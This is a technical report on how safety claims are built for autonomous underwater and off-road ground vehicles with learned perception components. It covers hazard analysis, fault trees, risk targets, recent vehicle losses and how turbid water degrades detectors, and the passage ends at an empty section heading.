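# Safety of autonomous underwater and ground vehicles that use machine learning

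## The vehicles, their learned components and what a safety claim is

An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) is an untethered, uncrewed submersible that carries out a mission without continuous human control. In this report, an unmanned ground vehicle (UGV) is an uncrewed land vehicle that drives itself for at least part of its task. Engineers used to build the software of both almost entirely from written rules, such as "if the seabed is closer than three metres, climb". They now add learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error. A learned component can recognise things that are hard to describe in written rules, such as a half-buried pipe or a passable stretch of grass. It can also make mistakes that no engineer foresaw, and the vehicle then acts on them. Much of the safety work on these vehicles aims to show, before a vehicle is deployed, that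 such mistakes will be rare or that something else will catch them.

Autonomous underwater vehicles (AUVs) are usually used for surveying and inspection. *Surveys, Offshore Energy Inspections Leverage Autonomous Technology* (Laursen, 2026) reports that the Norwegian Offshore Directorate put a new HUGIN, an AUV that can work 6,000 metres down, into service in June 2026. It also describes FlatFish, an AUV from the Italian contractor Saipem, which inspected structures and pipelines by itself in acceptance tests for the Brazilian oil company Petrobras. *PXGEO Secures Equinor Deal for Autonomous Subsea Inspection Trials* (Marine Technology News, 2026) reports that the Norwegian energy company Equinor has begun a nearshore trial in which a Saab Sabertooth vehicle is to dock and inspect subsea equipment using its own sonar and cameras.

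On land, the demand comes largely from supply work. Ukrainian ground robots carried out more than 100,000 frontline missions between the start of 2026 and August 20, and in one brigade about 19 of every 20 tasks were logistics or evacuation (Bidochko, 2026, *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*). The mission count covers ground robots in general, so it reflects the need for uncrewed haulage, not the reliability of self-driving. The US Marine Corps has ordered about a dozen self-driving off-road vehicles from Overland AI for $20 million and plans to use them first for resupply (Seck, 2026, *USMC awards $20 million contract for first autonomous ground vehicles*). The US Army plans to test supply-hauling robots for the Arctic at a camp in Minnesota (Peck, 2026, *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic*).

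### From sensor to actuator

Both kinds of vehicle run through the same chain many times a second. Learning has entered some links of it much more than others.

| Step | What comes out | AUV inspecting a pipeline | UGV carrying supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Images, echoes, distances, accelerations | Not learned | Not learned |
| Perception | Labels and shapes: pipe, seabed, rock, grass | Commonly learned | Commonly learned |
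| Localisation | Position, orientation, speed | Mostly written; learned aids exist | Mostly written |
| Planning | A path | Mostly written, but often follows learned perception | Search is written; terrain costs and motion model are often learned |
| Control | Commands for thrust, steering, throttle | Written core, sometimes with a learned correction | Written core, sometimes with a learned motion model |
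| Actuator | Movement | Not learned | Not learned |

*YOLO-Based Pipeline Monitoring in Challenging Visual Environments* (2025) uses a survey in which an AUV followed a one-kilometre pipeline at Porto, Portugal. The vehicle carried two downward-looking colour cameras, a side-scan sonar, which builds a picture of the seabed from the strength of returning echoes, and sensors for depth, altitude, velocity and acceleration. The perception step is a YOLO network, one of a family of neural networks that draw boxes around objects. It learns to recognise pipes from sonar images in which people have marked the pipe.

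The vehicle must also work out where it is. In a simulated AUV, *Real-time Seafloor Segmentation and Mapping* (2025) combines a Doppler velocity log (which measures speed by bouncing sound off the seabed), an inertial unit and a pressure sensor in an extended Kalman filter. The filter predicts the vehicle's state, compares the prediction with each new measurement, and moves the estimate part of the way towards the measurement:

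$$\hat{x} \leftarrow \hat{x} + K\,(z - h(\hat{x}))$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the predicted state, $z$ the measurement, $h(\hat{x})$ the measurement that the prediction implies, and $K$ a weight that grows as the sensor becomes more reliable relative to the prediction. None of these terms is learned. The estimate does drift, and an uncorrected velocity error of one centimetre per second puts the position 36 metres out after an hour. Some designers have added learned components to state estimation too. Singh, Dharmadhikari and Alexis (2025), in *Ariel Explores*, gave their underwater robot a learned prediction of its own velocity to help when camera images are poor, and tested it in a submarine dry dock in Trondheim.

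In the seafloor simulation, a neural network outlines a seagrass meadow in the camera image, planning software turns the outline into reference points, and the controller steers the AUV along them. Pipeline following works the same way, with a pipe in place of the meadow. This arrangement is simple, but no person checks the outline, so a wrong outline produces a wrong path. *Underwater Embodied Intelligence for Autonomous Robots* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) finds that engineers typically add learning to a classical controller rather than replace it. The classical part keeps the vehicle stable, while the learned part compensates for currents and for errors in the model of the vehicle. The learned part often does this by adjusting intermediate quantities, such as a desired turning rate, which established control laws then convert into thruster commands.

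Overland has released few details of the Marine Corps UGVs, but *AlphaTruck* (Rana, Thorpe and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller off-road vehicle from end to end. The truck is one-fifth scale, weighs 11 to 13 kilograms, and drives itself at 6 to 10 metres per second with room for a payload. Its sensors are a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances), a camera that also records depth, an inertial unit and a satellite receiver. The truck estimates its position about 200 times a second by matching successive lidar scans and combining the result with inertial readings, without any learned component. For perception, hand-written geometric code turns lidar points into a map of ground height, and a trained network labels surfaces and vegetation in the camera images.

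The planner then draws 600 candidate sequences of steering and throttle commands and predicts where each would take the truck over the next two seconds, in steps of 0.02 seconds, using a motion model $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)$, where $x_t$ is the truck's state and $u_t$ the command. In the standard form of this method each candidate $k$ gets a total cost $S_k$ for collisions, bad ground and slow progress, and the new plan is an average of the candidates with weights

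$$w_k = \frac{e^{-S_k/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{-S_j/\lambda}}$$

so that cheap candidates dominate; $\lambda$ sets by how much. The search is ordinary code. But the terrain cost inside $S_k$ can be learned, and so can $f$. If the terrain cost is wrong, a ditch looks cheap. If $f$ is wrong, the truck ends up somewhere other than on the trajectory that the planner checked for collisions. Rana and colleagues have a reason for accepting the second risk: simple formulas for vehicle motion suffice at low speed, but at high speed slip and drift dominate. The price is time. The planner runs 50 times a second with the formula and 30 times with a learned model of about 600,000 parameters, and at 10 metres per second the two-second look-ahead covers only 20 metres of ground.

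The last steps are conventional. The computer clips commands to safe ranges, a person with a radio transmitter can take over, and the speed controller cuts motor power when the radio link drops. This cutoff suits a test field better than a supply run beyond radio range.

Longer routes need another layer, because onboard sensors cover only the near surroundings. In *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation*, Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues (2026) trained a model on overhead data and 1,130 kilometres of human driving to predict where a vehicle can go. On seven routes at two sites, the model cut operator interventions by about 85 percent compared with a planner that had only local information. Operators were able to step in when the vehicle still needed help.

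### Water, rough ground and the absent operator

Sea water absorbs radio within a short distance, so underwater vehicles cannot use satellite positioning or ordinary remote control. Sound travels far but slowly, at roughly 1,500 metres per second, and carries little data. A warning from a vehicle 3,000 metres down takes two seconds to reach the ship and the reply takes two more, by which time an AUV moving at one metre per second has gone four metres. Xu and colleagues add that the difficulties make one another worse. Murky water degrades the images, a worse position estimate leads to a worse plan, and the corrections use up energy. These difficulties are acute during inspection, because the vehicle must come close to a structure to take useful pictures. The flow there pushes the vehicle about, and a small control error can end in a collision.

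Off road, the operator may be nearer, but the software can't rely on the conditions that make road driving tractable. There are no signs or road markings to show where the vehicle should travel (*Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles in Off-Road Environment Using Deep Learning*, 2025). *Autoware in Construction* (Otsuki, Emmey and colleagues, 2026) examines which parts of a widely used road-driving program would have to change before it could drive large dump trucks on construction sites. A map made in advance stays valid on roads, and the vehicle's position on a flat plane is often enough. Excavation keeps changing the ground on a construction site, and the software also needs the vehicle's height, roll and pitch. Dust hides objects, and the payload shifts the truck's centre of gravity.

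The ground itself can be an obstacle, but its shape alone does not determine whether a vehicle can cross it. Otsuki and colleagues give the example of a truck that may be able to cross a rut 30 centimetres deep but should avoid a rock 30 centimetres high, though this depends on the vehicle, its load and its speed. The navigation software in *An Open-Source LiDAR and Monocular Off-Road Autonomous Navigation Stack* (2026) cannot distinguish tall grass from trees or rocks, so it takes needless detours. A route free of obstacles may still be unsafe. *Verti-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for driving over steep and broken terrain, lists stability and wheel slip among the things an off-road planner must consider besides collision.

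The difference in satellite positioning between the two settings is less clear than it seems. Rana and colleagues call it often unreliable off road, while Otsuki and colleagues, whose sites lie under open sky, call it generally reliable. Knowing that a vehicle operates off road is not enough to tell whether it can rely on satellite positioning.

People are the first concern in both settings. On a work site, those at risk are labourers on foot and the drivers of other machines. Under water, they are divers. *AUGV expands Marine Corps EOD capability in Arctic Edge 26 exercise* (Rivera-Camacho, 2026) reports that US Marines dived at Kodiak, Alaska, in an exercise that also used uncrewed underwater vehicles. An evacuation robot carries the person it could harm. An AUV that strikes a pipeline can damage the pipe and, if the pipe leaks, the surrounding sea. The vehicle itself also matters, but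 how much depends on its use. No offshore survey company would accept the rate of loss that Bidochko describes, in which six robots were destroyed trying to fetch one trapped soldier before a seventh brought him out.

The harm an error can cause also depends on the vehicle's size. Overland's ULTRA, the vehicle pictured in the Marine Corps announcement, weighs 2,500 pounds and carries about 1,000 more. Fully loaded and at AlphaTruck's top speed, it would have about 130 times AlphaTruck's kinetic energy, so a perception error that would only break AlphaTruck's bumper could kill someone if ULTRA made it.

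### Why checking the code is not enough

In conventional software assurance, engineers specify in writing what the program must do, divide that specification into requirements for each part, write the code, and check it against the requirements by review, testing and sometimes proof. For example, if a vehicle must stop when an object is within two metres, a tester can place an object at 1.9 metres and then at 2.1 metres, and check that the vehicle stops only in the first case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes the matching form of safety argument, in which a top-level claim about the system is split into claims about its parts, each supported by evidence such as test coverage or a formal proof.

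Nobody can write the corresponding rule for "pipe". Instead, the developers of a pipe detector collect images, have people mark the pipes, and adjust the network's numerical weights until its output matches the marks. The labelled images serve as the specification, but it is incomplete because it gives the right answer only for those images. The remaining code is mostly multiplication and addition, and a reviewer can check that arithmetic without learning whether the network will find a pipe under a layer of silt. Test coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests have run, is also uninformative, because in a simple network a single image runs every line.

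The detector that Otsuki and colleagues describe shows how training data determines behaviour. A standard lidar model in the road-driving program has five classes: cars, trucks, buses, bicycles and pedestrians. It has no correct label for the excavators, cones, rocks and earth banks found on construction sites, because its developers built it for roads and not because its code is faulty.

Rules that an engineer can read can still be unsafe. The same program separates ground from objects by fixed thresholds on slope and height. On rough terrain, one setting marks uneven ground as an obstacle, while another classifies small rocks as ground. But an engineer can find the threshold responsible and predict what changing it will do, whereas developers mostly learn what a trained network does by running it.

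Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, argues that software engineers have looked for assurance in logic, whereas modern AI rests on statistics, so any assurance about its results can only be a statement of probability. Her main subject is generative AI, but the argument applies just as well to a pipe detector. Data determines nearly all of a learned component's behaviour, yet Shaw observes that engineers checked data less carefully than code even before machine learning. In July 2024 a flawed configuration file from the security company CrowdStrike brought down 8.5 million Windows computers, and the company at first said that it had validated the code months earlier and had only released data.

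### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety claim is a statement that the vehicle, or a part of it, is safe to a specified degree under specified conditions. Evidence is what someone has observed or proved. The argument is the set of reasons why the evidence supports the claim.

Suppose an operator claims that an AUV will stay at least two metres from the pipeline it inspects. The hazard, meaning the state that can lead to harm, is being closer than that. The argument might be that the AUV plans to keep three metres away, the detector locates the pipe to within half a metre, and the controller holds the planned distance to within half a metre. In the worst case the errors add up, leaving $3 - 0.5 - 0.5 = 2$ metres. The evidence is labelled images for the detector and tank-test logs for the controller.

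The arithmetic is sound, but the argument has two weak points. It assumes that the detector finds the pipe at all, and its evidence will be statistical, for example an error below half a metre in 990 of 1,000 test images. The other ten images break the guarantee, so the operator can claim only that the AUV will *probably* keep its distance. How probable this is depends on whether the test images resemble what the AUV will meet in use, so the evidence must also cover the steps before testing. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) sets out an argument for a neural network that covers the data (correctly labelled, representative, sufficient), then the design and training, and then the test results.

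The detector's half-metre error is tolerable at a distance of three metres but too large for a vehicle that has to dock. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) stresses that safety arguments about a learned component make sense only within the wider system and its context of use.

The stated conditions form the operating domain: the place, weather, visibility, terrain, current, speed and other traffic in which the vehicle is meant to work. If every test image came from water with five metres of visibility, the results support a claim about such water but not about water with two metres of visibility. Offshore Energy's *Saipem’s subsea drone clears tests with Petrobras ahead of offshore deployment* reports that the FlatFish tests took place in a controlled environment at Saipem's facility in Trieste, so they can support a claim about the vehicle's functions there.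 Petrobras drew a suitably modest conclusion and approved the next phase of the project, in the deep water where the vehicle is to work.

Operators can also limit the domain to what the evidence covers. Nieberg (2026), in *The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas*, describes a US Army trial of self-driving cars and vans on two bases. At Fort Benning, human drivers first map the approved routes, which leave out the airfield and ammunition points. A safety driver stays on board during testing. By contrast, Overland's chief executive told reporters that the Marine Corps vehicles could cross "a very wide range of different terrain", a claim that no test could disprove unless someone specifies the terrain.

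Off road, it is hard to specify the terrain in which a vehicle is meant to operate. Fraunhofer IESE's *Pioneering Situation-aware Autonomy and Safety for Off-Highway Machinery in Unpredictable Terrain* suggests describing this domain in layers: the shape and condition of the surface, fixed installations, temporary changes such as a trench or a fallen tree, moving people, animals and machines, weather and light, and digital information such as maps. Even so, there are too many combinations of conditions for a complete set of rules to be manageable, and some conditions, such as the friction of a rocky surface over the course of a day, are hard for the vehicle to sense. A narrow domain is easier to defend but limits the work the vehicle can do. The domain may also change after the safety evidence has been gathered. Otsuki and colleagues note that haul roads on a construction site stay stable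 for days to weeks, while the loading and dumping areas at either end change continuously.

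## From accidents to requirements on a single component

Four recent accidents, involving two AUVs and two uncrewed surface craft, provide little information about which hazards matter or how often they arise, and investigators have published a cause for only one of them. Engineers have therefore had to use the design of the vehicle and its mission to work out how good a pipe detector must be.

### Two lost AUVs and two surface collisions

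The University of Gothenburg used Ran, a seven-metre AUV, to map the underside of Antarctic ice. In early 2024, Ran went under the Dotson Ice Shelf and did not come out. The university's *Underwater vehicle gone missing under a glacier* explains that the team had programmed the route in advance and had no continuous contact with Ran under the ice, which is 200 to 500 metres thick. When Ran missed its meeting point, the team searched with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones, and found nothing. The International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration, Ran's research programme, thinks the vehicle is very likely still deep under the shelf.

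The team had prepared carefully, starting near the seabed and outside the ice and moving closer to the ice in stages. The project leader, Anna Wåhlin, said that more than 40 missions below ice had given the team confidence (National Oceanography Centre, 2024). After the loss, she said they knew only that something unexpected had happened. The team has suggested a mechanical fault, an ice ridge and even seals as possible causes, according to Ahmed (2026) in *A Submarine Found Something Strange On The Ocean Floor*. None of these accounts mentions a learned component. The University of Gothenburg's *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way* reports that a successor, due in the winter of 2026/27, will have more robust decision support for emergencies and improved navigation. Any vehicle that works under ice would benefit from both, so the upgrades don't indicate what failed on Ran.

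The second AUV disappeared in September 2026. Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced that they had captured a US Dive-LD, a 5.8-metre AUV made by the defence company Anduril, at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz. AsiaOne's *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that the Pentagon said an underwater drone had "malfunctioned" more than a day earlier while surveying, and that Anduril confirmed the loss of a vehicle. Both accounts could be true, since a disabled AUV is easy to pick up. But "malfunctioned" could mean a flooded hull, a dead battery or a navigation error, and neither the Pentagon nor Anduril said which part failed or whether it used machine learning.

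The two collisions involved surface craft, but they are relevant to AUVs because a surfaced AUV is also a small, low object among other traffic. On 19 September 2025, the crew transfer vessel Iceni Legend and X18, an uncrewed craft 4.58 metres long, collided in a wind farm off the east coast of England. X18, which was carrying out an underwater survey, sank. Iceni Legend took on water but returned to port, and nobody on board was hurt. The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) has finished investigating but has not yet published its conclusions. MAIB's *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026) lists what the investigators considered, including the conditions on the day, the vessels' ability to see and communicate with each other, and the regulation of uncrewed craft. It gives no cause and does not mention whether X18 had a learned component.

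Only the collision on Lake Erie has a published explanation. On 10 August 2024 a 45-foot recreational boat ran into a 15.7-foot research craft belonging to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), and one person was slightly injured. *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026) summarises the findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Only about a foot of the craft's hull showed above the water, radar was unlikely to pick it up, and it had no means of sounding a warning. It was holding its position automatically, returning to preset points whenever it drifted outside a 150-foot radius. A pilot on shore was watching, but too passively for the conditions. The craft could not assess or avoid nearby traffic. Schuler mentions no learned component, and the craft had nothing that could have recognised a boat,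 so the failure the NTSB describes was not one of misperception.

These casualties all happened on or under water, so they don't show how often UGVs cause harm in mines, on farms or in military use. They also give no reason to think that learned components are safe. Ran is missing, X18 is on the seabed and the Dive-LD is apparently in Iran, so their owners can't reach any data that the vehicles stored without transmitting. Even with a recovered vehicle, an investigator could blame a classifier only if the vehicle had recorded both the classifier's output and the camera images. Because accidents like these can't yield an error rate for a component, analysts instead start with the harm they want to prevent and work backwards through the design.

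### The BlueROV2 and its mission

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents such an analysis for a simulated AUV. Most of the team worked at the University of Liverpool and Heriot-Watt University. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funded their project, described on the University of Liverpool's *SOLITUDE* page, from 2020 to 2022.

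The simulated vehicle copies a BlueROV2 in the team's laboratory, a small submersible with eight thrusters, a stereo camera, a sonar and sensors for speed, acceleration and depth. The real vehicle has a tether for communication, but its software can drive it without a pilot. For perception, the software uses a YOLO detector, the same kind of network as in the Porto pipeline survey. The detector's output goes to software that avoids obstacles and plans a path, and a conventional controller turns the path into thruster commands. The simulated vehicle works in a copy of the laboratory's wave tank that contains the docking cage, a pipe, an oil barrel, a floating ball, a gas tank and a gas canister. The team collected the training images in a larger simulated pool to keep the detector from overfitting to the wave tank.

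The mission is to follow a series of waypoints, recognise and inspect the assets along the way, and dock. Asset owners, inspection companies and regulators each worry about different outcomes, and the team wrote down a list of properties that would satisfy them. Four concern the classifier:

- The vehicle recognises every asset that it has to inspect.
- It avoids all the obstacles it perceives.
- Once it has detected and recognised an asset, it stays at least a set minimum distance away.
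- It docks safely and reliably.

Two of these properties depend on what the vehicle has perceived. An AUV that fails to detect a pipe and hits it has still avoided every obstacle it perceived and kept its distance from every asset it recognised. On a literal reading, it has broken only the first property, which seems to be about survey quality. A safer wording would refer to the true distance between the vehicle and the pipe, whatever the detector reports. None of the four properties covers people, so an operator planning to use the vehicle near divers would have to add one that does.

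### Searching for deviations with guide words

The next step is a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method that chemical engineers developed in the 1970s. A team of experts divides the system into nodes, such as components or the data flows between them. For each node, the team lists attributes, such as the value of the data or its timing, and combines each attribute with a set of guide words: no, more, less, part of, other than, early, late. Each combination describes a possible deviation from what the designers intended. For instance, "late" combined with "data" could mean that the detector reports a pipe after the planner has already chosen a path. The team then records what could cause the deviation, what it could lead to, and what would prevent it or limit its effects.

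Dong and colleagues published part of their study. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022), from the same project, covers perception in the docking task in more detail. The table combines entries from both papers.

| Node | Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Proposed remedy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data from object detector to path planner | Wrong value | Misclassification | Erratic navigation, unsafe distance, collision, failed inspection | Acoustic guidance; minimum reliability for critical objects; greatest safe distance when uncertain | Dong and colleagues |
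| Data from camera to classifier | No action | Sensor data missing briefly | Erratic trajectory | Acoustic guidance; route mapped in advance; greatest safe distance when uncertain | Qi and colleagues |
| Data from camera to classifier | No action | Sensor data missing permanently | Insufficient energy | Check for blank images | Qi and colleagues |
| Labelling of training images | Wrong label | Human mistake | Low prediction accuracy | Check the labels | Qi and colleagues |

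The entry about labelling would not appear in an ordinary HAZOP, because it concerns an event months before the vehicle enters the water. Qi and colleagues argue that studying only the working vehicle can identify misclassification as a cause but cannot explain why it happens. They therefore repeat the HAZOP for the process of collecting data and training the network, and again for the layers inside the network. Hazards at these two levels are "latent", because no hardware moves and nothing can collide. The team also needed new guide words, including "perturbed" for data that an attacker has altered and "incapable" for data that nobody can label. Existing guide words took on new meanings, so "less", which might mean too little water in a chemical plant, means too little data here.

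Guide words help experts consider failures they would otherwise skip, but they are coarse when the failing part is a classifier. A detector for six objects can give each one any of five wrong labels, which makes 30 possible confusions. It can also miss any of the six, or report any of them when it isn't there, which brings the total to 42 kinds of mistake, all of which fit under "wrong value". Some are more dangerous than others. If the detector labels an oil barrel as a gas canister, the vehicle will probably keep the same distance, but if it labels a pipe as the docking cage, the vehicle may try to dock with the pipe. Dong and colleagues therefore argue that only safety-related mistakes should count towards the classifier's error rate, which requires someone to decide which mistakes are safety-related.

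A second difficulty is that people use a HAZOP to look for departures from the designers' intention. On Lake Erie, as far as Schuler's account goes, the craft held its position as its designers intended, but that intention was inadequate for water with other boats in it. For a learned component, the intention may not even be written down, since the labelled images stand in for it. The results of a HAZOP also depend on which experts take part. Qi and colleagues concede that the choice of guide words is quite subjective, and that their method of linking hazards across the three levels works only when the experts happen to use the same words.

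*Mission Assurance for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (Siil, 2021) starts instead from the objectives of an AUV's mission. It identifies the capabilities and systems that each objective needs, then examines how the failure of each system would affect the mission. The analyst fixes the most worrying failures and repeats the analysis. The worked example, an AUV on an underwater tourism mission, takes four rounds.

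### From misclassification to a fault tree

The causes and consequences listed in a HAZOP table have a many-to-many relationship. To find out how likely a consequence is, Dong and colleagues first extract single chains of events. The chain they present starts with a misclassified asset and ends, three intermediate events later, with the loss of a safe distance. In the software described above, the detector might label a pipe as something harmless, so the planner would not apply the minimum distance. The planner would then choose a path that passes too close, and the controller would follow it accurately. The vehicle would end up beside the pipe even though every component after the detector had worked correctly.

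Chains that end in the same event can then be joined into a fault tree. At the top is the event to be avoided, here the loss of a safe distance. At the bottom are basic events, for which Zhao (2021), in *Reliability Assessment For DL Classifiers & An Assurance Framework for LES*, a talk by one of the team, gives the examples of a misclassification, a misplaced box around an object and a hardware failure. Logic gates connect the levels. The event above an OR gate happens if any of the events below it happens, and the event above an AND gate happens only if all of them do. For two independent events with probabilities $a$ and $b$,

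$$P(\text{AND}) = ab, \qquad P(\text{OR}) = a + b - ab \approx a + b \ \text{ when both are small.}$$

Analysts can use the tree upwards, to calculate the risk of the top event from the component failure rates, or downwards, to divide a tolerable risk among the components. An invented example shows the downward calculation. Suppose an operator will tolerate an AUV coming within two metres of a pipeline on at most one mission in 1,000. The vehicle makes 20 close approaches per mission. It can come too close in either of two ways, which meet at an OR gate:

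- A control fault pushes it towards the pipe. Records from similar vehicles put this at 0.0002 per mission.
- The classifier mislabels the pipe during an approach, and a separate sonar alarm, which should stop the vehicle at short range, fails as well. These two events meet at an AND gate. The alarm fails in one approach out of 100.

Let $p$ be the probability that the classifier mislabels the pipe on a given approach. The risk per mission is then at most

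$$0.0002 + 20 \times p \times 0.01,$$

and keeping this below 0.001 requires $p \le 0.004$. The classifier may mislabel the pipe on one approach in 250. Without the alarm, the same target would allow only one error in 25,000 approaches. The AND gate has made the requirement 100 times easier, which is why the acoustic guidance in both hazard studies is so attractive: in a tree it would play the part of the sonar alarm.

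All of that benefit comes from multiplying $p$ by 0.01, and the multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. Suppose they are not. One approach in 20 is to a stretch where silt covers most of the pipe, so that the camera sees little and the echo is weak, and both the classifier and the alarm fail only there. Averaged over all approaches, their failure rates are still 0.004 and 0.01. On the silted stretches, though, they are 20 times higher, 0.08 and 0.2. If the failures are independent of each other within those stretches, both occur together on

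$$0.05 \times 0.08 \times 0.2 = 0.0008$$

of all approaches, where the simple product gave 0.00004. The risk per mission rises to about 0.016, 16 times the target, although neither component has become any worse than its test results showed.

The quantity that the tree really needs is the probability that the alarm fails *given that* the classifier has just failed. Call it $s$. The requirement becomes

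$$p \le \frac{0.00004}{s},$$

which allows one classifier error in 250 approaches if $s = 0.01$, one in 5,000 if $s = 0.2$, and one in 25,000 if the alarm always fails when the classifier does. Testing the two components separately cannot reveal $s$. The engineers would have to run both on the same approaches and look at what the alarm did each time the classifier was wrong. With a classifier that errs on 0.4 percent of approaches, a trial of 1,000 approaches would yield about four such occasions, too few to tell 0.01 from 0.2 with any confidence. Deliberately testing on silted pipe would produce more, but then the engineers must also know how much of the real pipeline is silted.

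The requirement must also match how engineers measure the classifier. Dong and colleagues express its reliability as a misclassification probability, the chance that it mislabels the next image it receives in use, and they estimate this for the BlueROV2's detector. But the fault tree in the example needs an error rate per approach. YOLO can process up to 100 images a second, so a ten-second approach could involve 1,000 images. The relationship between the two rates depends on whether the vehicle acts on a single image or on many together, and on how errors cluster, since successive images show the same pipe in the same light. A classifier that mislabels one image in 250 could mislabel a few images on most approaches, or every image on one approach in 250.

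Dong and colleagues expect analysts to repeat the whole procedure. A remedy found in the HAZOP may add a new safety property, which then needs its own HAZOP. If the classifier cannot meet the requirement derived from the tree, the team can retrain it, improve another component, or add a second barrier, and then recalculate. The result depends on the tree being complete, because any hazard the experts left out is in effect given a probability of zero.

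### Deciding how small the risk must be

The figure of one mission in 1,000 was an assumption, and the fault tree can't determine it. The acceptable rate depends partly on who would bear the loss. Anduril called the Dive-LD a system whose loss is "an expected possibility", and Wåhlin said that vanishing under the ice had always been a likely end for Ran. Owners can accept that risk for their own vehicles, but not on behalf of a diver or the company whose pipeline lies in the way, so the top event in the BlueROV2 study needs a target that other people would accept.

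Dong and colleagues describe several principles from existing regulation, including that the remaining risk must be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). This principle comes from UK law and applies in the nuclear industry, among others. Whether a further reduction is reasonable depends on the money and effort it would take. In the invented example with independent failures, halving the classifier's error rate from 0.004 to 0.002 would lower the risk by 0.0004 per mission. An operator that runs 500 missions a year would avoid one unsafe approach every five years. If one in ten unsafe approaches ended in a strike costing $5 million, the saving would average $100,000 a year. If the operator could halve the error rate by spending $20,000 a year on more training images, that would be reasonably practicable, and the operator should do it even if the vehicle already met its target.

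A different principle requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. French railway law contains such a rule, called "globally at least equivalent", and US regulators apply a similar test to new medical devices. This gives a definite number if someone has measured the safety of the existing system. It can also be less demanding than ALARP. If the present method brought people or equipment too close to the pipeline on one inspection in 200, an AUV that came too close on one in 250 would pass, even if its operator could have made it safer at little cost. Another principle, minimum endogenous mortality, compares the added risk with the natural death rate of the group least likely to die. It could set a limit for harm to divers but not for damage to a pipe.

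Dong and colleagues favour comparing their AUV with the average performance of human divers and of the operators who steer inspection vehicles remotely. They point to self-driving cars, for which researchers have proposed targets ranging from as safe as human drivers to a hundred times safer, measured in deaths per mile. Aviation likewise began with historical accident rates that people had accepted. The comparison is sensible for underwater inspection because an AUV takes over work that divers and remote operators already do, but it needs a common measure for harm to people and damage to the pipe. Replacing a diver with an AUV removes a danger to the diver and may add a danger to the pipe. A target based only on damage to the pipe would ignore the diver's safety, which is probably the best reason for the replacement.

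The larger obstacle is a possible lack of historical data on divers and remote operators, which Dong and colleagues warn could make the comparison impossible. They do not set a target, though Zhao suggested in the talk that regulators or industry standards would eventually provide one. In the meantime, the team urged manufacturers, operators and users to start collecting the data. To be useful in a fault tree, the records would have to include inspections on which nothing went wrong, because calculating an accident rate requires the total number of inspections.

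## How learned perception fails under water and off road

The fault tree for the pipeline AUV needed a single figure for how often the classifier mislabels the pipe on an approach, but that rate changes with the conditions. A detector that finds pipes in clear water may miss them in silty water, and a terrain model that works in summer may fail in snow. Some of these failures come from the physics of the sensors, and others occur because the training data did not include what the vehicle later encountered.

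### Cameras in murky water

The light that reaches an underwater camera comes partly from the object and partly from the water in between. The water absorbs some of the object's light and scatters some of it aside, while suspended particles reflect stray light into the lens, an effect known as backscatter. In the simplest form of the standard model, an object of true brightness $J$ at distance $z$ appears with brightness

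$$I = J e^{-\beta z} + B\,(1 - e^{-\beta z}),$$

where $B$ is the brightness of the backscatter and $\beta$ is larger in more turbid (cloudier) water. The difference between a pipe and the sand behind it therefore shrinks by the factor $e^{-\beta z}$. Suppose that pipe and sand differ by 50 grey levels close up and that $\beta$ is 0.5 per metre. At three metres they differ by 11 levels, and at six metres by two or three.

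Ismiroglou, Bengtson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aesthetics*, argue that a network can largely learn to cope with changes in colour or contrast that leave shapes intact. But if a pipe and the sand around it end up with the same pixel values, or scattering blurs the edge between them, the information may be permanently lost. To measure the effect, the team fixed objects to a Lego baseplate in a tank, photographed them with four cameras, and added oat milk in steps until the water was opaque. This gave 1,320 images of 33 scenes at ten levels of turbidity. Because nothing in the tank moved, outlines drawn on the clear-water images were still correct for images too cloudy for a person to outline.

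The team then trained three networks to outline the objects. All three did worse as turbidity rose, even when they had trained on equally turbid images, so unfamiliarity can't fully explain the decline. Training on turbid images improved results in turbid water, but adding the most turbid images made some networks worse in clear water. Because the water was clouded with oat milk rather than silt, and the same objects appeared in training and testing, the experiment is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size at sea.

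Natural images show a similar pattern. A detector such as YOLO passes the image through layers of learned filters, proposes boxes, gives each box a score for each class, and keeps the boxes that score above a threshold. A lower threshold finds more objects but raises more false alarms. In *Why Domain Matters*, Wille, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected 18,852 images of sea urchins, sea cucumbers, scallops and starfish in mixed conditions. They trained three detectors on 70 percent of the images and tested them on held-back images, scoring each condition separately. Their score, mAP50, runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a detector finds more objects with fewer false boxes. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half the area the two boxes cover together. This ratio is called intersection over union (IoU).

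On average, the detectors scored 17 points lower in poor visibility than in good visibility, 10 points lower in dark images than in bright ones, and 16 points lower on small objects than on large ones. The causes are hard to separate. For example, images with a blue cast were rare in training, but the detectors scored 20 points higher on them than on images with natural colours, probably because blue water tends to be clear.

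The labels are least reliable where detectors struggle. When professional annotators relabelled 4,260 of these images, the number of marked animals rose from 34,433 to 72,982. Wille and colleagues found that small objects, crowded scenes and dark images needed the most corrections. A detector tested against the old labels would have been penalized for correctly detecting animals that had not been labelled.

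### Echoes and shadows

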